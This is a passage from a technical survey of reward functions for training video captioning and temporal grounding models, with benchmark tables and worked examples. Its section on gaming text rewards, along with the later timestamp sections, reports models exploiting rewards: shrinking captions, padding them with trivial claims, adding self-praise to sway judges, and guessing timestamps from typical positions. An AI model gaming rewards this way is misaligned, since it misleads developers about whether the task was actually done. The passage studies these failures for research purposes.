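In a question-based check, a text-only model reads the caption and answers multiple-choice questions. Suppose there are three questions with four options each, about what the woman slices, how she cooks it and what she does before slicing. The caption contains the answers to the first two, but the model has to guess the third, so the expected score is 2.25/3, or 0.75. The glass board doesn't lower the score unless a question is about it.

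The table compares this caption with two others that differ only in the board.

| Board in the caption | Claim check | Three questions | Same questions plus one about the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Not mentioned | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Glass | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.56 |

Judging by these numbers, a question-based reward encourages a model to include details it doubts, while CuRe encourages it to leave them out. If a model isn't sure what the board is made of, naming a material is worthwhile under the claim check only if the model has at least a 74 percent chance of being right. With the question about the board, naming one is worthwhile as soon as the chance exceeds 25 percent, because a text-only model can only guess when the caption doesn't mention the material.

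### Checking every claim

CuRe scores a caption in five steps.

1. A language model splits the caption into claims and sorts them into ten categories, such as actions, objects, attributes and camera work.
2. A large vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-235B, labels each claim as supported by the video, in conflict with it or uncertain.
3. The same model matches the supported claims with those in a reference caption by Gemini 3.0 Pro. Each claim can match only once.
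4. A matched claim earns 1 point, a supported claim that isn't in the reference earns 0.5, and any other claim earns 0. Precision is the average over the caption's claims. Recall is based on the share of reference claims that the caption covers, with limited credit for supported extras.
5. A program averages the categories, giving actions the most weight, and combines precision and recall. It subtracts up to 0.2 if the caption has more than 1.5 times as many claims as the reference.

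Because of the half credit in step 4, adding a true detail to an accurate caption can lower its reward. The version of the cooking caption that doesn't mention the board earns 0.88. If the woman is wearing an apron and the reference doesn't mention it, adding "She wears an apron" lowers the reward to 0.80. Recall rises slightly, but precision falls from 1 to 0.875. Although CuRe checks claims against the video, it still pulls captions toward the details in Gemini's reference.

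Gao and colleagues compared several rewards, starting each run from the same fine-tuned model. On VCapsBench, a text-only model answers questions from the caption. Coverage is the percentage of questions that the caption answers, and the error rate is the percentage of those answers that are wrong.

| Reward | DREAM-1K precision | DREAM-1K recall | VCapsBench coverage | VCapsBench error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
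| None, supervised fine-tuning only | 31.4 | 38.8 | 77.5 | 16.8 |
| Holistic judge | 36.5 | 38.4 | 77.3 | 15.7 |
| Claims, without half credit or cap | 42.0 | 36.0 | 78.0 | 16.6 |
| CuRe precision only | 43.1 | 34.6 | 77.8 | 15.1 |
| CuRe recall only | 36.4 | 39.9 | 78.5 | 16.3 |
| Full CuRe | 48.2 | 36.3 | 78.6 | 13.8 |

The holistic judge helped, but the full claim check added another 11.7 points of precision. The precision-only and recall-only runs moved in the expected directions. It is less clear why the full reward beat the precision-only reward on precision. The paper lists the length penalty only for the full version, which may explain part of the difference. Chance may also explain some of it, since each row is a single run.

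CuRe's verifier and trained model both come from the Qwen3-VL family, so the verifier may accept mistakes that both models tend to make. CuRe also checks claims against the whole video rather than a specific interval, so a dense captioner would earn the same credit for "She slices a tomato" even if it gave that caption the timestamps for frying.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VCap*, use the video more sparingly. A judge model receives the video, a reference caption and the new caption. It looks for claims in the reference that the new caption omits or contradicts, then checks only those against the video. Where the video contradicts the reference, the judge does not penalize the new caption. The judge then scores correctness, completeness and text quality from 0 to 10. For videos, it repeats the process on a random segment to catch brief events it could miss in the full video.

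This method can miss inventions on subjects that the reference doesn't mention. Lu and colleagues model the problem by treating a video as N facts, of which the reference covers m at random. The chance that all e errors in a caption fall outside the reference is

(N − m)/N × (N − m − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − m − e + 1)/(N − e + 1).

If a reference covers 20 of 100 facts and a description gets three of the 100 wrong at random, there is a 51 percent chance that the reference covers none of the errors. The real chance may be higher if models make most of their mistakes on minor details, since references tend to omit those.

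The results fit this weakness. After two rounds of VCap training, coverage on VCapsBench rose from 71.7 to 83.6 percent, but the error rate also rose, from 11.8 to 13.7 percent. CuRe, which checks every claim, lowered the error rate while raising coverage by about a point. The two papers started from different models, so the contrast is only suggestive. VCap's scores also matched people's preferences on only 61.1 percent of image caption pairs, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

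### Comparing objects, relations and order

A correct statement about an event can rest on wrong details. Quan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Grounded*, tested this with 200 examples that people had checked. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL got the main relation right in 36.6 percent of them. In those cases, it got the supporting attribute right only 59.7 percent of the time. When it got both right, it was still wrong more than a fifth of the time about whether an object was present.

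Their reward has three parts. The first turns the new caption and a reference caption into scene graphs, which are lists of objects, attributes and relations. A program pairs the entries one to one and calculates

score = 2m / (entries in the caption + entries in the reference),

where m counts exact matches as 1 and near matches by their similarity in meaning. The one-to-one pairing stops a model from earning credit twice by naming one object with two synonyms.

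Credit for near matches can, however, give a caption a higher score for naming a wrong object than for leaving it out. Suppose the reference has three objects (woman, tomato and board) and the caption has woman, carrot and board. If the program gives "carrot" a similarity of 0.5 to "tomato", the object score is 2 × 2.5 / 6, or 0.83. Leaving out "carrot" would lower the score to 2 × 2 / 5, or 0.80.

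The second and third parts are yes-or-no questions about the video. One set covers the order and repetition of events (for example, "Did the woman slice the tomato before she fried it?"). The other covers objects, attributes and relations. Most of the questions come from the reference caption. If the new caption conflicts with the reference, a program adds a question about the conflict, such as "Is the board glass?", with "no" as the correct answer.

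The model under training answers these questions itself while watching the video, so the score measures what it can recognize more than what it wrote. If it writes "glass board" but answers "no" when asked whether the board is glass, the answer counts as correct. If it had answered three of four other questions correctly, the false caption would raise its score from 0.75 to 0.80. The two question-based parts of the reward have weights of 0.25 and 0.35, compared with 0.15 for the scene graph, so most of the reward has this weakness.

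Training nevertheless improved the results. In the test on 200 examples, accuracy on the main relation rose by 11.2 points. The supporting attribute was right 18.7 points more often when the relation was right, and object presence improved by 13.8 points when both were right. On two benchmarks for hallucination, the average rose from 61.3 to 65.1. Removing one part at a time gave these averages:

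- **No questions about facts:** 63.0
- **No scene graph:** 63.8
- **No questions about order:** 64.1

On two benchmarks for understanding time, dropping the questions about order lowered the average most, from 61.6 to 60.7. All these benchmarks mainly test question answering. On VDC, which tests captions directly, accuracy rose only from 44.0 to 44.8 percent. Quan and colleagues' evidence that the model recognizes more is therefore stronger than their evidence that it writes much better captions.

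### Questions for a model that cannot see the video

CapRL++ tests how useful a caption is for answering questions about the video. Large vision-language models write multiple-choice questions for each training video in advance. A filter keeps a question only if a model answers it correctly with the video and incorrectly without it, so general knowledge alone should not be enough to answer it. During training, a text-only model reads each sampled caption and answers eight randomly drawn questions with the options shuffled. The percentage of correct answers is the main part of the reward.

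This reverses the usual hybrid reward, since CapRL++ tests the text and checks only the form of the timestamps. The format score is

½ × (share of timestamps that are valid) + ½ × (1 if the start times are in order, otherwise 0).

An interval is valid if it doesn't end before it starts. For the cooking clip, a model could get full marks for format by writing 0–1, 1–2 and 2–3 seconds for the washing, slicing and frying, even though nearly all the times are wrong.

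Some of the questions ask about time, such as when a man first opens a door. A caption with invented timestamps would lead the text-only model to the wrong option, so timing affects the reward even though no program compares the caption's intervals with annotated ones.

Temporal accuracy improved. Yang and colleagues measured it by giving a text-only model the finished caption and asking it to find events from TimeLens-Bench, a set of grounding problems based on three datasets.

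| Captioner | Charades | ActivityNet | QVHighlights | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B before training | 14.9 | 8.9 | 7.4 | 10.4 |
| Same model, trained with a judge reward | 27.6 | 14.1 | 13.1 | 18.3 |
| Same model, trained with CapRL++ | 34.3 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| TimeLens-8B, trained for grounding | 31.0 | 23.4 | 23.1 | 25.8 |

The mean score doubled, and on Charades it passed that of a larger model trained specifically for grounding. But this test can't show whether the gain came from more accurate timestamps or fuller captions. A text-only model can't locate an event that the caption doesn't mention, so a fuller caption can score higher even if its timestamps are no more accurate. CapRL++ captions were fuller, with recall of actions on another benchmark, CaReBench, rising from 23.9 to 40.6 percent.

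It is also unclear which part of the reward helped. The model can't have learned when events happen from the format score, which doesn't depend on the video. The questions about time are the more likely cause, and Yang and colleagues credit them, but they don't report a run without those questions. Training on images alone raised the ActivityNet score from 8.9 to only 10.3, while training on videos alone raised it to 14.1. So most of the gain seems to depend on training with video, but a judge reward also produced much of it.

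A second experiment suggests that the timestamps are accurate enough to teach other models. Yang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model called Molmo2 twice, once on CapRL++ captions of a large video collection and once on GPT-4o captions of the same videos. Its grounding score was higher with the CapRL++ captions, at 31.4 versus 14.8 on Charades and 23.1 versus 10.2 on ActivityNet. Part of the gap arises because CapRL++ captions include explicit timestamps, regardless of their accuracy.

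The captions became less precise as they grew fuller. On CaReBench, precision fell from 81.5 to 70.5 percent for actions and from 80.3 to 70.6 percent for objects. Yang and colleagues attribute this partly to true details that the references lack, but they acknowledge some hallucinations.

### Tying the words to the right seconds

CuRe checks whether a claim is true somewhere in a video, but not whether it is true at the stated time. CycleGRPO, covered earlier, links text to time by rewarding descriptions that lead back to their intervals. Other rewards test this link in different ways.

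Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal-Aware Reasoning Optimization for Video Temporal Grounding*, test whether a grounding model's reasoning depends on the order of the frames. Their method, TaRO, shuffles the frames around the true start and end of the event and leaves the rest of the video alone. It then calculates how likely the model would be to write the same reasoning for each version of the video:

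d = average log-probability with the original video − average log-probability with the shuffled one.

A large drop suggests that the reasoning relied on what happens near the boundaries. An output earns a bonus if its d is above the group's average and its interval overlaps the annotated one well enough. The overlap requirement stops a model from earning the bonus with confident reasoning about the wrong event.

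On Charades-STA, this reward alone raised the share of predictions with an IoU above 0.5 from 61.1 to 63.1 percent. Adding a warm-up stage that taught the model to reason from timed captions raised the share to 64.8 percent. Shuffling the whole video instead of the boundaries gave 63.5 percent, perhaps because a fully scrambled video is too easy to recognize.

TaRO measures how much the text depends on the video, not whether it is true. "The knife starts cutting the carrot at 12 seconds" might become much less likely when the frames are shuffled, because the cutting no longer starts at a clear moment. But the word "carrot" could remain just as likely. Zheng and colleagues also found that the reasoning sometimes identified the right times but the final answer contradicted them. When they turned off reasoning after training, the Charades-STA score stayed at 64.8 percent, and the QVHighlights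 score fell only from 69.4 to 67.9.

*SER* (2026) scores the meaning of the evidence that a model cites, not just how well the interval overlaps an annotation. A second vision-language model, called the referee, judges whether the evidence is relevant. Suppose the question is which vegetable the woman cooks, and the annotator marked the part where she slices a tomato. The part where she washes the tomato also shows the answer, so the referee could accept it even though its IoU with the annotation would be 0. *SER* reports high agreement between the referee's scores and the average ratings of three people on 750 examples. The default referee, InternVL3-8B, is fairly small, so its perception errors could still affect the reward.

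*Towards One-to-Many Temporal Grounding* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) combines a temporal reward with a caption reward for queries that match several separate intervals. Xu and colleagues report that supervised fine-tuning raised their main F1 score from 0.21 to 34.81, and reinforcement learning with both rewards raised it to 43.65. The gain from reinforcement learning doesn't show how much the caption reward contributed.

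Their model, OMTG, produced captions that contained answers to almost none of DOVE's questions. Its training included a caption reward, so checking only timestamps can't explain why the captions were so sparse. A caption reward designed to help with grounding may do little to make descriptions more complete.

### How models game text rewards

A model can score well on any measure of content without describing the video better, and several teams have seen this happen in training.

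A reward that gives precision too much weight can favor very short captions. Chen and colleagues trained VersaVid-R1, later renamed VidBridge-R1, with a reward that adds event recall to weighted event precision. A judge model calculates both by comparing the caption with a reference. Suppose the reference has ten events. A short caption with two events, both correct, has a recall of 0.2 and a precision of 1. A fuller caption with six events, four of them correct, has a recall of 0.4 and a precision of 0.67. The short caption scores higher if precision has a weight of 1 (1.20 to 1.07), but the fuller one scores higher if the weight is 0.5 (0.73 to 0.70).

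In training runs on captioning data alone, the model learned the same shortcut and wrote extremely short captions at full weight. The first three scores in the table are from DREAM-1K. VidCapBench tests whether a judge model can answer questions from the caption.

| Reward | Precision | Recall | F1 | VidCapBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision weight | 48.6 | 29.9 | 37.0 | 10.3 |
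| Half precision weight | 35.6 | 30.6 | 32.9 | 12.2 |
| Half precision weight and keyword reward | 40.4 | 30.6 | 34.8 | 13.0 |

The model that gamed the reward had the best F1 on DREAM-1K, which uses the same kind of event matching. The problem showed up only on the question-based benchmark, where halving the weight raised accuracy by 1.9 points.

The keyword reward gives a bonus for up to two words about time and a penalty for words that signal speculation. It raised precision by 4.8 points without lowering recall. A model can put time words in a false sentence as easily as in a true one, so Chen and colleagues cap the bonus and give it a low weight.

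A question-based reward encourages long captions, since every extra detail might answer a question. When Yang and colleagues trained without a length reward, captions kept growing until more than 30 percent of them hit the maximum length and were cut off. Their length reward is 1 for captions of up to 2,048 tokens and falls to 0 at 3,072. With it, captions settled at a stable length and scored about as well on video benchmarks, and generation during training was about 9 percent faster. But 2,048 tokens is generous for training clips that mostly last under 30 seconds, and the length reward doesn't penalize padding below that limit.

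Claim checks can also reward captions for making more claims if every true claim counts toward recall. Gao and colleagues found that their model could raise its recall by adding true but redundant details. They therefore count no more extra claims than the number of reference claims the caption missed. Suppose a caption matches three of five reference claims and adds 20 trivial but true ones. Without the cap, recall would rise from 0.60 to 0.87. With the cap, it rises only to 0.67. The full reward gave better precision and a lower error rate than simple claim counting, but the paper reports no run that isolates the cap's effect.

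A model trained with a holistic judge can learn to match the judge's biases instead of describing the video. Yang and colleagues trained an image captioner with two different judges. One judge, trained on short captions, scored brief ones higher, and the captions shrank until the model wrote only ":description". The other scored long answers higher, and the model wrote long passages only weakly related to the image. The captions were tested by having a text-only model answer questions from them. The average score was 39.9 before training, 38.4 with the first judge and 42.5 with the second. Replacing the judges with multiple-choice questions raised it to 48.3.

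A model can also include praise for its own caption in the text. VCap's text-quality score penalizes remarks such as "all elements have been described", which add no information about the video but might lead a judge to rate the caption as complete.

Holistic judges don't always fail this badly. In CuRe's comparison, one improved precision by 5.2 points while lowering recall by only 0.4 points. The results depend heavily on which judge developers choose and what they have it score, and they may not discover its biases until training has exploited them.

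### Cost, references and blind spots

Most of these rewards need some text about each training video. CuRe and VCap can overrule a false reference by checking the video. VersaVid-R1's event matching can't check the video, so it counts a true event as an error if the reference leaves it out. CapRL++ needs no reference caption, but its questions similarly determine which facts matter.

| Reward | Text needed for each video | Hallucinations it can catch | Omissions it can catch | Main cost |
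|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic judge | Depends on the judge | Those the judge notices | Those the judge notices | A judge call for each caption |
| CuRe | Reference caption | Any claim, if the verifier is right | Facts in the reference | Splitting, checking and matching the claims in every caption |
| VCap | Reference caption | Conflicts with the reference | Facts in the reference | A judge call for the video and another for a segment |
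| Scene graphs and yes-or-no questions, by Quan and colleagues | Reference caption | Some conflicts with the reference | Facts in the reference | Parsing, plus the model's own answers |
| Event precision and recall in VersaVid-R1 | Reference caption | Events missing from the reference, even true ones | Events in the reference | Judge calls to extract and compare events |
| CapRL++ | Multiple-choice questions | Claims that lead to a wrong answer | Facts in the questions | Eight text-only answers for each caption |
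| TaRO | None beyond the annotated interval | None directly | None directly | 13.8 percent more training time |

Omissions take less work to detect than hallucinations. Every caption of a video should contain the same facts, so developers can prepare them once as questions or reference claims. Quan and colleagues used a small local parser to process all 1,891 training captions in about 18 minutes, while GPT-5.4 mini would have taken 109 minutes and cost about $3.52. The parser's output was usable for 86.7 percent of sampled sentences, compared with 87.1 percent for GPT-5.4 mini.

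Hallucinations are harder to check for because nobody can list in advance every false detail a model might produce, so a verifier model has to check the new claims in each sampled caption against the video. CuRe's reinforcement learning stage used 8,000 videos with eight captions each and took about 2,000 GPU-hours, or nearly two GPU-minutes per caption. Gao and colleagues say the computing time limited how many verifiers they could compare and kept them from repeating their runs.

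## How far the timestamp check can be trusted

A hybrid reward leaves the text unchecked and assumes that the timestamps are checked well. The timestamp check is less reliable than the simple arithmetic of IoU suggests, because many annotated intervals are wrong and a model can sometimes match a correct interval without finding the event in the video. Models also sometimes recognize an event but give the wrong times for it.

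### Errors in the annotations

*TimeLens* audits three widely used test sets. Annotators watched the videos without seeing the original times. They looked for inaccurate intervals and for queries that were unclear, repeated another query, or matched several events or none. The annotator who found an error fixed it, and a second person checked the result. In Charades-STA, 20.6 percent of samples had a query that nearly duplicated another for the same video, and 34.9 percent had inaccurate intervals.

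The annotators revised or replaced 73 percent of the sentences in the corrected Charades-STA, 70 percent in a sample of ActivityNet Captions and 56 percent in QVHighlights. They kept the other sentences but refined their intervals. A badly worded sentence may still have had a good interval, so these shares don't measure how many intervals were wrong.

The corrections reversed the ranking of models on Charades-STA. The table gives mean IoU, as reported in the *TimeLens* supplement.

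| Model | Original annotations | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| VideoChat-R1 | 60.8 | 33.7 |
| Time-R1 | 58.1 | 36.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 43.6 | 39.3 |
| TimeLens-7B | 42.3 | 48.8 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 34.6 | 52.8 |
| GPT-5 | 28.4 | 40.5 |

VideoChat-R1 and Time-R1 both started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Reinforcement learning seems to have added 17 and 15 points to their respective scores on Charades-STA's original annotations, but both models score below Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the corrected ones. VideoChat-R1 trained on Charades-STA's training data, so it may have learned how those annotators tended to place boundaries instead of how to find events more accurately. Time-R1 did learn something more general, since it beats Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the corrected versions of ActivityNet (33.1 to 31.4) and QVHighlights (49.2 to 31.6).

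The two columns are not fully comparable. The first three scores on the original annotations come from other papers, whose test settings may differ. The annotators also replaced so many sentences that the two columns partly report scores on different questions.

Errors in training labels matter more when the labels are used to compute a reward. Suppose the knife in the cooking clip really moves from 10 to 20 seconds, but the annotator marked 12 to 22. An accurate output earns 0.67, and one that repeats the annotator's mistake earns 1. Random mistakes would partly cancel out over thousands of videos, but the model would learn any mistake the annotators tended to share.

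According to *TimeLens*, a sample of existing training data had an even higher error rate than the test sets. *TimeLens* used Gemini-2.5-Pro to write new queries and intervals for the training videos. Training on the new labels instead of the old ones raised the model's mean IoU by about 12 points on each of the three corrected benchmarks. Even with the new labels, benchmark accuracy fell when training continued after the IoU reward had stopped rising, so a steady reward doesn't mean that accuracy is being maintained.

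### Guessing from typical positions

Before language models became the standard tool for this task, researchers trained smaller networks for it, some of which barely used the video. In *Uncovering Hidden Challenges in Query-Based Video Moment Retrieval*, Otani, Nakashima and colleagues (2020) built three baselines that guessed timestamps without the video. The simplest used only the typical positions of annotated events. Another also used the first verb of the query, and the third was a neural network given the full query.

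Knowing where events typically occur in a video helps predict their timestamps. In Charades-STA, events often start at the very beginning and last about a fifth of the video. People tend to open things early in a clip and leave at the end. The guesser that used the verb beat several trained video models on Charades-STA, and the neural network came close to the best models on ActivityNet Captions.

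Otani and colleagues then cut the test videos into short segments and shuffled them, which should make a model that relies on the video do much worse. One leading model, 2D-TAN, scored almost the same as before on both Charades-STA and ActivityNet, and 67.9 percent of its ActivityNet predictions didn't change. Another, SCDM, got much worse on Charades-STA but not on ActivityNet.

A model can also locate events without the query. *Learning Sample Importance for Cross-Scenario Video Temporal Grounding* (2022) describes a test in which models received ActivityNet videos with every word of the query masked. They still located many of the annotated moments, because some kinds of content and some intervals are much more common in the annotations than others.

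In training, such regularities can make guessing more rewarding than searching the video. Suppose annotators placed 60 percent of all door openings at 0 to 8 seconds. A model that always answers "0 to 8 seconds" receives an average reward of at least 0.60, which is more than a model receives if it finds every opening but only with an IoU of 0.55. If GRPO samples both kinds of output, it will tend to reinforce the guess.

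Human performance on these datasets was also low. Otani and colleagues had five people mark the interval for each of more than 2,000 queries, then picked the person who agreed best with the other four on each query. That person's interval had an IoU above 0.5 with the official one for only 52.1 percent of queries in Charades-STA and 44.4 percent in ActivityNet Captions. Time-R1 passes the same threshold on 60.8 percent of Charades-STA queries. The samples differ, but a model that matches the labels more often than people do has probably learned some patterns specific to the dataset as well as how to find events.

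Newer benchmarks remove some of the clues that let a model guess timestamps without watching the video. The rules for the corrected *TimeLens* sets exclude queries such as "ending credits", which give away the event's position. But if people tend to open doors near the start of a clip, accurate annotations will preserve that pattern. Measuring how well a model can still guess requires running it with the video removed or shuffled.

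### A penalty for poor intervals

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VideoTemp-o3*, argue that rewarding overlap alone may lead the model to pick arbitrary intervals during training to collect reward. Their model skims a long video, chooses an interval and watches it at a higher frame rate, then either answers the question or chooses again. The reward adds up scores for answer accuracy, format and the interval's overlap (IoU), and subtracts 0.1 if the IoU is below 0.1.

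The table compares this reward with simpler ones. VideoMMMU and VideoMME again measure question answering, and the ReXTime column gives mean IoU.

| Training | VideoMMMU | VideoMME | ReXTime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 48.7 | 60.6 | 23.7 |
| Reinforcement learning without an overlap reward | 51.6 | 63.3 | 26.2 |
| With bare overlap | 44.2 | 63.7 | 23.8 |
| With overlap and the penalty | 53.2 | 64.5 | 29.5 |

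A bare overlap reward did worse than no overlap reward on VideoMMMU and ReXTime, but slightly better on VideoMME.

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, training went badly with the bare overlap reward. The IoU reward stayed roughly flat, the total reward fell, and more outputs broke the required format. Mean IoU on ReXTime ended almost exactly where supervised fine-tuning had left it. Liu and colleagues call the problem reward hacking, but a model that hacks a reward earns more of it without doing the task better, and these results don't show that the model had found an easy way to earn overlap.

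It is also unclear why such a small penalty helped so much. If every output in a group misses the event completely, subtracting 0.1 from each reward leaves their advantages unchanged. The penalty matters only when a group contains both poor and better intervals, because it widens the gap between them. It also doesn't discourage very broad guesses. For the slicing event in the 50-second cooking clip, the answer "0 to 50 seconds" has an IoU of 0.2 and receives no penalty.

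### Moving the event and asking again

If a model has really found an event, its answer should survive a change of wording and should follow the event when someone moves it. Jung, Xiao and colleagues, in *On the Consistency of Video Large Language Models in Temporal Comprehension*, tested this on events that models had already located with an IoU of at least 0.5. They used three main tests:

- **Reworded query:** The model receives the same request in different words and should give a similar interval.
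- **Moved event:** The event's frames now appear at another point in the video, and the model's interval should move with them.
- **Confirmation:** The model has to say whether the event happens in the interval it gave. Half the sentences are subtly false, so guessing scores about 50 percent.

These are the percentages of located events on which four models passed, using videos from Charades-STA.

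| Model | Reworded query | Moved event | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeChat | 82.1 | 18.5 | 45.9 |
| VTimeLLM | 83.2 | 26.9 | 43.7 |
| GPT-4o | 74.3 | 32.8 | 62.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 85.7 | 71.7 | 65.8 |

TimeChat and VTimeLLM, which were built for tasks involving timestamps, handled reworded queries well, but when the event was moved within the video, their answers usually failed to move with it. Some general-purpose models barely changed their answers at all. For VideoChat2 and Video-LLaVA, the intervals given before and after the move had an average IoU of about 0.8 with each other, although the event's old and new positions overlapped by only 20 percent on average. These models apparently relied on the query and on where events typically occur, so their original high overlap with the event came mostly from chance or from these patterns.

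Failing to confirm an event is weaker evidence, because a model might detect the event but answer yes-or-no questions poorly. VTG-LLM, another model built for timestamps, scored 23.1 percent on confirmation, far below chance, which suggests that it had trouble with the question rather than the video. Jung and colleagues suspect that training on timestamps had reduced such models' ability to answer questions.

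More training on timestamps didn't solve either problem. Supervised fine-tuning on Charades-STA raised the share of events TimeChat located from 30.5 to 55.8 percent. But of the events it located, it passed the moved-event test on only 18.9 percent, almost the same share as before, and the confirmation test on 30.0 percent. Although this was not reinforcement learning, an IoU reward computed on unaltered videos would do little to stop a model guessing from position, because events would be in their usual places there too.

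Jung and colleagues got better results by adding examples in which the sentence or the interval was wrong and the model had to correct it. TimeChat then located 76.2 percent of events and passed the moved-event test on 47.5 percent of them and the confirmation test on 58.8 percent. So practice in checking what happens in an interval also made the intervals more accurate. Video-LLaMA also located more events with this training, 54.4 percent compared with 45.1 percent after ordinary fine-tuning, but its answers followed a moved event no more often.

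The models in these tests date from 2023 and 2024, and Gemini 1.5 Flash was already far ahead of the others on moved events, so the low scores may not apply to current models. Researchers could still run the same tests on any model trained with a timestamp reward.

### Recognizing an event but giving the wrong time

Newer models respond to the video around an event's boundaries. In *CAVE*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured an existing grounding model's attention, the weight it gives each part of its input, as it wrote start and end times. The frames around a true boundary received more attention than about 83 percent of equally long windows in the same video.

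Attention to the right frames often didn't lead to the right times. Jia and colleagues counted the evidence as strong when attention near both true boundaries was above the video's average. On the three corrected *TimeLens* benchmarks, 22 to 33 percent of examples had strong evidence but an IoU below 0.5, and these made up more than half of all failures. Many correct intervals came without strong evidence.

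Neither result is conclusive. "Above average" is a low threshold, although some mismatches remained when Jia and colleagues raised it. Attention doesn't show what a model did with a frame. If a model answers correctly without strong attention at both boundaries, it may have guessed, or it may have used information from other frames or earlier layers of the network.

CAVE adds a reward for attention. After each interval, the model writes a start marker and an end marker. Each marker gets a reward if it attends more to frames near the true boundary than to other prominent frames. The reward has full weight while the group's mean IoU is 0.3 or less and falls to zero at 0.6. With this reward, mean IoU rose from 48.5 to 50.0 on Charades, from 43.3 to 47.0 on ActivityNet and from 54.3 to 60.2 on QVHighlights.

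When Jia and colleagues compared outputs with nearly equal IoU, CAVE's correct answers more often came with strong attention at the boundaries. This method checks more than the final numbers, but it still takes the boundaries from the annotations and doesn't check the content of descriptions.

*Your VLM Already Knows When* (Huang, Devereux and Wang, 2026) gives more direct evidence that models can recognize events they fail to time. The researchers first looked at wrong timestamps from three models trained for such tasks. In 77 to 80 percent of cases, the model had put most of its probability on the wrong answer instead of spreading it over several. An error detector based on how spread out the probability was did worse than a random one, so a developer can't filter out bad timestamps by keeping only high-confidence answers.

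They then stopped asking the model for timestamps. Instead, a program showed it short clips from across the video and asked whether each one showed the event. The program ranked the clips by the probability of "yes", searched more closely around the top three and placed an interval of fixed length on the final choice. The models received no further training. The table gives the percentage of Charades-STA queries with an IoU above 0.5.

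| Model | Asked for timestamps | Asked yes or no about clips |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 3.8 | 53.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.4 | 56.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 0.1 | 47.0 |
| mPLUG-Owl3-7B | 2.3 | 39.7 |

Part of the gain comes from fixing formatting failures. InternVL2 mostly answered with the full length of the video, and LLaVA-NeXT-Video often gave no readable times. Qwen2.5-VL reaches 53.6 percent when it uses its built-in time format, only about 3 points below the yes-or-no method.

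The fixed length also helps. Huang and colleagues set it to 8 seconds, the average event length in the Charades-STA training data. If every event lasted 8 seconds in a 30-second video, a randomly placed 8-second interval would have an IoU of at least 0.5 about 23 percent of the time. Real events vary in length, so the true figure would be lower, but chance overlap could still account for a good part of InternVL2's improvement.

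A separate test avoids this problem. Huang and colleagues gave InternVL2 the annotated clip and an equally long clip from elsewhere in the same video, and it assigned a higher probability of "yes" to the annotated clip 80.5 percent of the time. The same model placed only 3.8 percent of its own intervals well, so it could recognize much more than its timestamps suggested.

### Giving more weight to neglected seconds

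Plain IoU counts every correctly covered second equally. Cho, Jhoo and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Scalar IoU*, instead give more weight to the parts of the annotated interval that few of the group's outputs cover. The weight of a moment t is proportional to

1 + a × (1 − 2C(t)),

where C(t) is the share of outputs that cover it. The strength a is 1 minus the average IoU between pairs of outputs, but never less than 0.3, so the weights vary more when the outputs disagree. Moments that no output covers keep a weight of 1 before the program rescales all the weights to average 1 over the annotated interval. The reward is the weighted overlap divided by the ordinary union.

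Suppose the slicing event has an annotated interval of 12 to 22 seconds. Three outputs predict 12 to 18 and a fourth predicts 16 to 22. All four have an IoU of 0.60, so plain IoU gives them equal rewards, which provide no training signal for GRPO. Under the new rule, the first three receive 0.48 each and the fourth receives 0.65, because only the fourth covers the last four seconds. The advantages become −0.58 for each of the first three and +1.73 for the fourth.

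This gives GRPO something to learn from, but the annotation still determines which seconds count as correct. If the slicing ended at 18 seconds and the annotator marked four seconds too many, the first three outputs were exactly right. Plain IoU would not have changed their probability, while the new reward lowers it. So the method could amplify this kind of labeling error.

Averaged over QVHighlights and Charades-STA, mean IoU rose from 54.8 percent with plain IoU as the reward to 59.2 percent with the new reward. With the strength held constant, mean IoU reached at most 57.5 percent. These scores use the original annotations instead of the corrected *TimeLens* versions, so some of the gain could come from matching the annotators' habits more closely.

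Cho and colleagues also looked at the first time interval in each model's reasoning. On ActivityNet, this interval tended to be too early for a model trained with plain IoU. For a model trained with TaRO, which compares original and shuffled frames, it stayed close to the start of the video even when the event came later. The new reward reduced this bias. Events in these datasets often begin near the start, so the bias looks like the old tendency to guess from position, though a model might also mention the opening first because it describes the video in order.

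### What better labels would fix

Better labels would remove duplicate queries and misplaced boundaries. These faults make scores unreliable, but they aren't evidence that a model failed to see an event. A model that timed an event perfectly would still lose points if the annotator had marked the wrong seconds. Much of the disagreement between human annotators also makes scores unreliable without showing that a model missed anything, since the start of an event is often a matter of judgment.

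Better labels would not stop a model from scoring well by guessing. High overlap is weak evidence that a model saw the event, most clearly because models that never received the video could still guess well, predictions held up after shuffling, and predicted intervals stayed put when the event moved. These results come from models released by 2024. The evidence on current models trained with reinforcement learning is less direct, mainly cases where the interval is correct without strong attention at both boundaries, or where the reasoning starts too early in the video. VideoChat-R1's lower score on the corrected annotations involves both bad labels and guessing, because the model seems to have learned the faults in the original labels.

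The yes-or-no experiments and most of CAVE's mismatches concern low timestamp scores instead. They suggest that true descriptions may often come with wrong timestamps, and a timestamp reward would penalize those descriptions.

Moving the event to a different time in the video would help separate these cases, and it needs little new annotation because the experimenter knows the new timestamps. If the predicted interval moves with the event, it must depend on the video, though the accompanying description could still be false.

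## What audits find in the text of trained models

A model can find the right timestamps and still describe the events falsely, so researchers have also examined the model's reasoning and captions. The reasoning comes before the answer, and an application may never show it to the user. A caption is all or part of the answer. Most published timestamp rewards leave reasoning unchecked, but users of dense captioning mainly read captions, so a finding about one may not apply to the other.

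### Reasoning that contradicts the answer

In *Video-R2*, Maaz, Rasheed and colleagues (2025) introduced two measures of reasoning and applied them to five models that answer questions about videos. All five started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and were trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering.

**Think-Answer Consistency** measures whether the reasoning leads to the answer. A language model separately extracts the conclusion of the reasoning and the final answer. The score is the percentage of correctly answered questions on which the two match.

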